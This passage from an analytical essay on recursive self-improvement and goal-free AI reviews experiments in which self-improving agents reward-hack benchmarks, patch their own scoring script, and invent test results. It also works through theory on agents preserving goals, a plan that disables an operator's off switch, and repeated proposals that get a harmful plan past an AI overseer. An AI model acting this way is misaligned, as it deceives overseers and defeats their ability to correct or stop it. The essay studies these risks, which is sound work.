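Srikanth and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SpecBench, also tested whether the new agents exploited public scores less. They again used kernel-writing tasks, none of which had been used in selection. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster on its own but, when used to train a model, crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the best agent after 47 rewrites, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the company's product.

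The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of only nine of the 38 combinations of kernel and model. If the combinations were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points, but they are not fully independent because the same kernel can appear with more than one model. All the new agents in this test also came from a single run of the loop, and another run might have produced agents that hacked more.

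Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. One candidate is an instruction that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the language model that the score depends on hidden data and that it should prefer approaches likely to generalise. The loop may have kept this instruction because it improved private scores, which would be an example of the separation working as intended.

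The final agent also repaired part of its own test. On one task, the script that computed the private score crashed whenever any test case failed, and the agent's new code included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the system repaired a broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But this fault took points away, so repairing it probably raised the grade. The loop could have kept a patch that exploited a fault in the agent's favour for the same reason. The repair also shows that the scorer was not fully isolated, since code written for the agent could change how the scoring script ran.

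At least one rule in the final agent had no effect on the held-out runs. The rule penalises solutions whose scores lie far from the median of the best few, to avoid choosing one that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed it, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. jacobt's complexity penalty would favour a version without this rule. Srikanth and colleagues also say that their agents are complex and difficult to interpret, and that they can't tell which components matter and which are left over from earlier rewrites. People who can't tell what a component is for will also find it hard to check whether it does anything harmful.

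The test of whether self-improvement speeds up was inconclusive. An agent from the middle of the main run took over proposing rewrites and finished almost level with the company's product. The agent neared its final score after about 20 steps and the product after about 40, but each had only three runs.

### A penalty on running costs

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, come closer to jacobt's complexity penalty. Their system also rewrites the code around a fixed language model, but it puts several limits on the rewrites. It allows fewer changes per rewrite as the search goes on, rejects changes that mention particular test tasks, and marks components for deletion if they have stopped producing gains. It also applies a rule to any rewrite whose gain is too large to be noise:

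extra cost ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score.

The designers can limit how many more tokens the agent uses after a rewrite, based on how many points the rewrite gains. If they allow 5% more plus 2% for every point gained, the agent may use at most 11% more tokens after a rewrite that gains three points.

Success rose by 6.0 points on the coding tasks used for selection and by 1.8 points on SWE-bench, which the search never used. The resulting agents used 30% fewer tokens than those from an unrestricted search. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that an unrestricted version scored highest on its selection tasks, but that its average on other benchmarks stayed within a point of the starting agent's. This supports jacobt's view that a penalty can reduce overfitting. However, Xia and colleagues penalise model use rather than code length, and they add a separate check for task-specific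 content because a short exploit can take little compute to run.

### Weighing the two results

One Darwin Gödel Machine experiment produced a version that cheated to get a perfect score, while AIDE² produced agents that cheated less. These results do not conflict, because the Darwin Gödel Machine version exploited the score used to select it, whereas the AIDE² result measures how often agents exploited a visible score on unrelated tasks. An agent could cheat less on the kernel tasks and still get part of its private grade from a loophole that nobody has found.

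The systems also differ in ways that would affect the amount of hacking. The tool-use experiment had three tasks and a check that depended on the agent's own records. AIDE² had a varied set of tasks, and its grade came from private data. A trick that works on one kind of task adds little to an average over many kinds. The tool-use experiment also used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, while AIDE² used Gemini 3 Flash for the research and Claude Opus 4.7 for the rewriting.

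Srikanth and colleagues did not report running AIDE² twice from the same start, once selecting on private scores and once on public ones, which would be needed to measure how much the private grade contributed. Their result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a private grade reduces hacking, and even the final agent hacked in about a third of cases. The tool-use result can support a firmer conclusion, because premise 5 is a claim that something can never happen, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

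### How strong the evidence is across the field

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* covers 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently. These figures may be too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding of the papers, and in a random sample that people checked, the figures were 45% and 14%.

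Twenty-six studies made the stronger claim that a system had become better at improving systems. Of these, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. Without these controls, the comparison can mislead. Suppose that any improver gains 0.1 when it starts from program A and 0.8 when it starts from program B. If the earlier improver starts from A and the later one from B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good.

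In 24 of the 114 studies, researchers reported gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an independent test. Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine raised its success rate on Polyglot, the benchmark that supplied its selection tasks, from 50.8% to 93.3%, but it gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. A robot-learning system accepted changes only after they had passed several tests, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. It had learned to exploit a loophole in a scorer that a programmer could describe in one line. The region that counted as success was a sphere, and the robot stopped exactly on its surface.

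### Selecting rewrites without a score

Ren and colleagues asked whether a coding agent could improve without any score. In each round of their system, ELITE, a language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The system applies each improvement to a separate copy of that agent. Simple automatic checks remove versions that don't run or lack necessary parts. The model then compares the remaining versions and combines the changes that fit together into one new agent, which starts the next round if it passes similar checks. No version attempts a benchmark task until the process is over.

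ELITE raised the agent's success rate on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which credits agents with their descendants' results, reached 88.3%, but both had used those same tasks to select agents. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the older systems gained almost nothing. ELITE took about five hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

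Ren and colleagues also tried a version that tested the seven candidates in each round on half of the Pro tasks and kept the best. It scored higher than ELITE on Pro (91.7%) but lower on the other benchmarks (70.0% against 73.3%, and 62.0% against 69.3%). This fits the idea that selecting on a fixed set of problems partly rewards fitting that set, though they ran this version only once.

ELITE has no score for a rewrite to exploit, so it avoids the loopholes that undermine premise 5. It also goes further than jacobt did, because it is a self-improving system with no objective function anywhere in its loop. The language model judges which changes are good, so if it prefers the wrong things, there is no test result to show the mistake. In one run, two of the five accepted agents did worse than their parents, and the system had no way to detect this. Without the automatic checks, average success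 over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes a compromise in which a language model compares rewritten agents in pairs and picks the one that looks better, and the system spends its testing budget on the most promising agents first. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. After 30 rewrites, the best agent solved 35.1% of Polyglot, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent after 80. The language model never sees the tasks, so a rewrite can't be picked for storing answers. It could still be picked because it looks better than it is. Later tests would expose some of these cases, but the model's picks also influence which agents become parents of further rewrites.

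### Language models as seeds

jacobt required people to write the seed themselves, in good faith and without drives relating to the outside world. On the surface, the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed meets this condition, since it consists of a short program with two tools and a prompt. Almost all of its ability, though, comes from a language model that the program calls. Nobody wrote that model line by line, and nobody can inspect it for aims as one might inspect a short program. The same is true of AIDE² and ELITE.

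These experiments provide limited evidence about the 2012 proposal because none of them used a hand-written seed. In the 2012 analogy, the wood-chopping peasant had a computer but no manual. A language model in effect starts with the manual, since it already has knowledge of operating systems, test scripts and ways of cheating on them. The loop does not have to discover any of this in small rewarded steps. A hand-written seed would presumably take much longer to find a loophole like the one in the tool-use experiment, and probably much longer to find anything useful.

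When the language model is frozen, selection can also change only the rest of the system. The loop can add an instruction that makes the model more careful, as AIDE² did, or remove a record that would have exposed a fault, but it can't remove a tendency from the model itself. A preference for simple code, as in *autoresearch*, would not affect whatever is inside the language model, and a person who read every rewrite would not see it either.

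Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agent from inventing test results. This tendency came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody had programmed it into the agent, and the loop did not select for it. The programmers found out about it only by watching the agent work.

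## Whether a system without goals stays that way

A self-improving system that uses a language model starts with that model's habits. Premise 6 is about a solver that starts with no goals, and says it will not gain any by rewriting itself or by being used. The premise could fail if the solver rewrote itself into a utility maximiser, or if people used it to build one.

### Omohundro's argument for rewriting

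The usual reason to expect a system to turn itself into a maximiser comes from Omohundro, who argued in stages:

1. An intelligent system tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world.
2. Changing its own software is an unusually valuable action, because a faster algorithm helps at every later step.
3. A bad change also lasts. If a rewrite slightly alters the goal, the system will act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. It therefore has a reason to study itself closely before changing anything.
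4. Later versions will rewrite themselves too. They may lose a goal that is only implicit in a tangle of code, so the system has a reason to state its goal explicitly.
5. Because a utility function can weigh conflicting goals, the explicit goal becomes one, and the system then protects it.

Omohundro doubted that designers could block this process. A system without access to its own code could write a separate program to do the improved computation, or add a layer of software that it was free to edit. He knew of only three exceptions to the rule that systems protect their utility functions, and thought the first two unlikely in practice. In the first, the utility function refers to its own stored value. In the second, it takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. In the third, a system adds a desire for revenge and reveals it to rivals to make its threats credible.

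This argument depends on its first step, which assumes a system that already seeks goals. The abstract of Omohundro's 2008 paper predicts these tendencies in advanced systems "of any design", but the paper begins by deriving them for goal-seeking systems. In the LessWrong discussion *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, the original poster asked why a program that just happens to make intelligent decisions would try to stabilise its goals. One commenter, making the same complaint as Karnofsky, compared the argument to "P implies P". Another asked where IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would get an urge to protect its quiz skills if someone added general intelligence to it.

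The defenders had two main replies. The first was that a capable system needs a model of the world, which will include the system itself, and the simplest description of itself will probably mention its goals. This explains how a system that has goals might discover them, but a system without goals would discover that it had none, or would describe itself in terms of a goal with no reason to protect that goal.

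The second reply was that competence in many areas is goal-directedness, because being competent means achieving whatever the task requires. The poster imagined someone who competently saves people on Mondays and kills them on Tuesdays. It seems easier to call this person competent without assigning them a goal than to invent one that covers both. jacobt's solver, like a chess engine, can be competent at each puzzle without carrying any aim over to the next.

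The poster eventually concluded that a self-improving AI would not necessarily settle on fixed values, but that this was little comfort because an AI without them could still destroy humanity. That seems right. Omohundro's argument gives a system that already has preferences about the future a reason to make its goals explicit, but it gives the 2012 solver no reason to develop them in the first place.

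### Satisficers

Designs that have goals but do not maximise are a harder test of whether self-modification leads to maximising. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that it often does. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its level is 9, it accepts a 90% chance of ten paperclips.

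Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality:

E[U if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U if a satisficer of U exists].

A maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. If reaching that level takes a complicated plan, and rewriting itself is easy, a satisficer can turn itself into a maximiser that works out the plan.

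Armstrong's post cites a commenter's example in which Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes through to a final round. In the final she is offered 9 paperclips, and if she refuses them she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected total is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would hold out for 10, and her expected total would be (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, which is enough.

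Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she chose a plan for the whole game before the toss and stuck to it. But she would still act like a maximiser in the final, which is what people worried about.

Another objection was that Armstrong should have capped utility itself, not expected utility. If Sally's utility is the number of paperclips up to a maximum of 9, a tenth paperclip is worthless to her, so both strategies give 8.5 and she has no reason to change. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it, while an agent with capped utility would consider it almost worthless. Armstrong answered that an agent with capped utility is already a maximiser, because once it has nine paperclips it can still raise its expected utility by counting them again and again.

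The title claims more than the argument proves, because a satisficer that already expects to reach its target level has no objection to becoming a maximiser but no particular reason to become one either. A system is reflectively stable in some respect if, given a choice of successors, it will build only ones that think as it does in that respect. *Reflective stability* explains that a satisficer is not reflectively stable, because it will approve of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximiser. A satisficer could also build a separate maximiser to do the work, and that maximiser might carry on after the satisficer had what it needed.

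### Agents that aim for the middle

In 2017 Armstrong described a class of agents that generally do not become maximisers. An agent in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* chooses its policy to maximise

f(E(U)),

where E(U) is the expected utility of the policy and f is a function that neither rises throughout nor falls throughout. A satisficer's f jumps from 0 to 1 at its level and stays there, so the policy with the highest expected utility always passes. If f falls again further up, that policy can fail.

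In Armstrong's example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and f is 1 when expected utility is between 4 and 6 and 0 otherwise. Chance removes one of the actions, and the agent chooses between the other two. A policy says what to choose from each pair:

| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | No |
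| Always the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | No |
| Circular | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Circular, reversed | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

The other four fixed policies average 3.33 or 6.67, so only the circular ones work. The circular policies resemble the preferences of Omohundro's traveller, but this agent gets exactly what it was designed to get. The agent is a clear counterexample to the idea that every agent that can modify itself has a reason to become an expected utility maximiser.

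The design is not safe, however. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could mix an extreme plan with a useless one. If taking over a factory gives 10 and doing nothing gives 0, tossing a coin between them gives 5 on average. The agent can also have a reason to avoid information. In the discussion, someone imagined an agent that wants its confidence in a claim to stay between 40% and 60%. That agent does better not to watch a videotape that would settle the matter. The same discussion describes the design as "highly unstable", because it will usually turn into something else very quickly.

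### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative, the quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, using the weights from the base distribution. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

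This limits how much more likely a dangerous action can become. Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions. Even if the action ranks at the very top, where a maximiser would take it every time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000 decisions, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. Taylor proved the general result that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of using the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

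Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor can multiply across actions. If a disaster requires three separate actions, each with a base probability of 1 in 1,000, a person would take all three about once in a billion tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chose each action separately could make each action ten times as likely and the disaster a thousand times as likely.

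A quantilizer has some protection against becoming a maximiser because maximising, though a good way to satisfice, is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people in the base distribution almost never hand control to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, even when that would give the highest utility.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* sets out, and then disputes, the standard objection that an agent able to edit itself has a reason to stop choosing at random. An agent that tosses a coin between an action worth 10 and one worth 8 averages 9, but it would get 10 by always taking the better action. For any single utility function, a random mixture is optimal only if every action in it is optimal.

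The post avoids this by judging each mixture of actions against a set of utility functions and counting only the worst result. Suppose ten actions each seem to be worth 10 and are equally likely in the base distribution. These values may be wrong, but by at most 1 on average over that distribution. All of the error could fall on one action, which would then really be worth 0. An agent that always picks the same action therefore has a worst case of 0, while an agent that picks evenly among the ten has a worst case of 9 on average. The second agent would be worse off by its own standard if it stopped randomising, so it has a reason to continue.

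One commenter on the post objected that the limit on the error hides most of the difficulty. A simple base distribution doesn't clearly separate plans that build a powerful optimiser from those that don't, so "build an optimiser" may be the most common of the highest-ranked plans. If so, a quantilizer will often build one. A base distribution copied from human behaviour may exclude editing a quantilizer's code, since people have no such code, but it could still include building a new machine.

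### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's claim about goal preservation into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They studied an agent that can replace its policy or utility function at every step. Whether these changes are harmless depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Foresees how a rewrite changes its later actions | Result |
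|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current one | No | Is indifferent to rewrites, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | Yes | Makes only harmless rewrites |

The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to change its utility function to "return 1". A hedonistic agent uses the bug, because every future then looks perfect. A realistic agent values an action a combined with a new policy π′ as

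Q(a, π′) = E[ u + γ V(π′) ].

Here u is the utility of the next step, V(π′) is the value of all later steps if the agent follows π′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. The agent calculates both terms with its current utility function. It can foresee that a version that rated every outcome as satisfactory would play bad chess, so it leaves the function alone. It might still tamper with the program that reports its game results, a case the theorem does not cover.

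The realistic agent's stability is a disadvantage if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, because it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also switch off its own learning or exploration if these lower expected utility by its present standards.

The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when it doesn't. If each choice can fall short of the best by an amount ε, then after t steps of possible self-modification the worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

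min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss starts at 0.01, reaches about 0.1 after 23 steps, and reaches the maximum possible loss of 10 after about 67 steps. The loss grows this way because discounting makes great damage 60 steps later count as only a tiny loss now. An agent that tolerates tiny losses may therefore accept a rewrite that will cause such damage.

Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information do not deteriorate like this. If the error is in the utility function, the corresponding loss is 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 in the same example, however long the agent runs. Tětek and colleagues derived worst cases for an agent that can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct. Real systems may do much better, although they also choose imperfectly.

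### What reaches a solver without preferences

Omohundro, Armstrong and Everitt all considered systems that evaluate a successor by what it will do. jacobt's solver instead writes a program that the scorer will grade highly, and nothing in its design makes it compare the futures that different successors would bring about. So none of these arguments shows that the solver would become a maximiser.

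A realistic agent keeps its goals because it can foresee what would happen if it lost them, and prefers to avoid that. A solver without preferences has no such reason to keep its successors free of goals. It is closest to the ignorant agent, which is indifferent to rewrites and may make a bad one by accident. The loop will reject an accidental rewrite that lowers the score, but it accepts a successor with goals if that successor solves the puzzles better, much as a satisficer accepts a maximiser.

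jacobt's inheritance argument therefore depends on every rewrite going well. If one accepted rewrite in 1,000 introduced a lasting aim that the score did not penalise, the chance of at least one such rewrite among 500 would be about 39%. Later rewrites could remove most such aims by accident too. An aim that included its own survival would be harder to lose, because the solver would have a reason to write it into each successor. The absence of goals cannot protect itself in this way.

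That route to goals needs an accident, a poorly chosen seed or a score that rewards them. The other route only needs a user.

### Building an agent out of answers

A commenter on *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* pointed out that a working solver would make it straightforward to create a human-level AI with a utility function. A user would ask the solver for a good approximate model of its observations of the real world, then for a good plan to achieve some goal according to that model.

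Both requests fit jacobt's format. The first, finding a model that balances simplicity against fit to the data, was one of the uses jacobt listed. For the second, the user writes an answer checker that runs the model on a proposed plan and scores the outcome. A short script could then carry out the first step of the plan, add the new observations to the data and ask again.

Suppose the goal is to win as many games of chess as possible in a year. According to the model, the machine will win 100 games if it runs all year, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off halfway through. A plan that leaves the switch alone has an expected total of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 wins. A plan that disables the switch has an expected total of 100, so the checker ranks it higher. The solver has no interest in staying on. It prints the second plan because of that ranking, just as it prints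 "0,1,2,4" for the subset-sum puzzle because that answer passes the check.

jacobt's safeguards do not cover this case. Greedy acceptance discourages plans that run from one puzzle to the next, but here the whole plan is the answer to one puzzle. Isolation stops mattering once a person or a script acts on the answer. The solver, the model and the checker might each be harmless on a shelf, and the script may be only a few lines long, but together they pursue an outcome and change their plans when circumstances change. The goal is in the checker, where the user put it.

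jacobt had suggested something similar as a benefit. If people could write an exact specification of a friendly AI, meaning one that acts in accordance with human values, the solver could write a program to meet it. Without a specification, it could learn from people's ratings of proposed designs and produce one that they would rate highly. jacobt admitted that this might lead to designs that were good at persuading people. When someone questioned the first idea, jacobt replied that knowing what it means to maximise paperclips does not make anyone good at it, and that the solver would supply the missing ability. It would supply that ability to anyone who asked.

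The commenter thought that removing people from the process would make the system far more effective, so someone would eventually do it. The situation would be stable only while a very safety-conscious project had a monopoly on the technology. Premise 6 can be true of the solver's code but false of what happens when people use it.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Karnofsky's "tool" software leaves the final decision to a person, who could refuse to disable an off switch. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement is unstable, mainly because the people who use AI compete with one another.

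Agents have an economic advantage because they can act without waiting for human approval. If a system needs a second to reach a decision and a person needs ten minutes to approve it, the system is idle more than 99% of the time. A company that drops the approval step can make hundreds of decisions in the time its rival makes one.

Gwern also argued that agents would be better at thinking. A system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and how to adjust its own design. Suppose a million items are in order and a hidden boundary divides them into two groups. A learner that chooses which items to ask about can halve the range each time and find the boundary in about 20 questions. One that receives labelled items at random would need hundreds of thousands to locate it exactly. If this advantage is general, a rule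 against taking actions will also make a system less intelligent.

The argument is persuasive about systems that choose actions, but less so about systems with lasting aims. Deciding which part of a puzzle to work on next is an action in Gwern's sense, and a chess engine does something similar when it decides which moves to examine more deeply. Buying data or running an experiment is different because it affects the outside world. Developers have already moved a long way in this direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a language model that people had given a tool for running commands.

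Shah, too, thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems by default. People have goals and want machines that help achieve them. Goal-directed systems can also find methods that people would not have thought of, as AlphaGo did with move 37. The stated aim of reinforcement learning is to maximise reward over time. Humans, the clearest example of general intelligence, also seem fairly goal-directed, though Shah considered this weak evidence because evolution is only one way to produce intelligence. He was less convinced by the argument that goal-directed systems are easier to predict, because predictability is a weak reason to build such systems if they tend to cause catastrophes.

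Shah concluded that researchers should look for other ways to get the same abilities. A person could set an AI's task every morning and let it plan for that day only, though he thought that very powerful planning over a single day was probably unsafe too. An AI could learn to reason as people do, then reason for longer than a person could. Or it could remain uncertain about what people want and ask them when the possibilities differ greatly.

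A critic of the second idea argued that a system which imitates a goal-directed person must itself become goal-directed to predict what that person would do in a new situation. Shah partly agreed, but pointed to an assistant whose aims change whenever its user's aims change. Such an assistant pursues goals but has little reason to defend them, so it might not resist being switched off. Unlike having no goals, this safeguard depends on the assistant continuing to follow its user.

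### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the most developed current effort to build a highly capable AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes the design, called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it, describes the principle as separating understanding of the world from preferences about how it should turn out.

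Bengio and colleagues divided agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is supposed to keep the intelligence while restricting the other two. One component, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. Another, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. In idealised form,

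P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories and P(theory | data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data | theory). jacobt's induction problem used the same product, but jacobt's solver would return only the single best model. Scientist AI averages over many.

The choice between using only the most probable theory and averaging over all of them matters most when the theories disagree about danger. Suppose one theory has a probability of 60% and implies a 0.1% risk of harm from some action, while a rival theory has a probability of 40% and implies a 20% risk. The average risk is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.06%, so a rule that blocks any action with a risk above 1% would block this one if it used the average, but allow it if it used only the more probable theory.

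Bengio and colleagues want the system to make predictions as if it did not exist or could not affect anything, to prevent the self-fulfilling forecasts that worried Demski. A forecast of a bank's failure would then leave out any panic the forecast might cause. This removes a reason to steer events, but it also makes some forecasts wrong in the real world, where people read them and react.

LawZero hopes that such a system could speed up scientific discovery and oversee AI agents. As an overseer, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, a slide presentation of the idea, lists intention and capability as the two conditions for causing harm. An overseer can therefore be very capable without causing harm, as long as it has no harmful intention.

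In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a framework for AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. It addresses the problem that systems trained to imitate people and optimise outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone noticing. The safety case goes well beyond the 2012 proposal, which relied on a story about a locked room. But a safety case for a predictor still has to hold for the trained network that people actually run. Training on predictions could produce a network with a learned goal that predicts well because doing so serves that goal, as Hubinger and colleagues warned about trained systems in general.

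*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Bengio's method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. Its other main objection is that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if the method worked, and that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as an agent.

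Even a perfectly honest predictor could serve as the solver in the 2012 commenter's recipe. A user could ask how likely each of a thousand plans is to achieve some goal, carry out the best one, and repeat. Using the predictor as an overseer has a related weakness, because the agent it oversees can keep proposing plans until one passes. If the overseer approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 5,000 independent harmful plans has about a 39% chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that learned from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

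According to the slides, the design is not enough by itself. They recommend global governance as well as technical safeguards, because harm can occur even if only some people are misguided, greedy or competing with one another.
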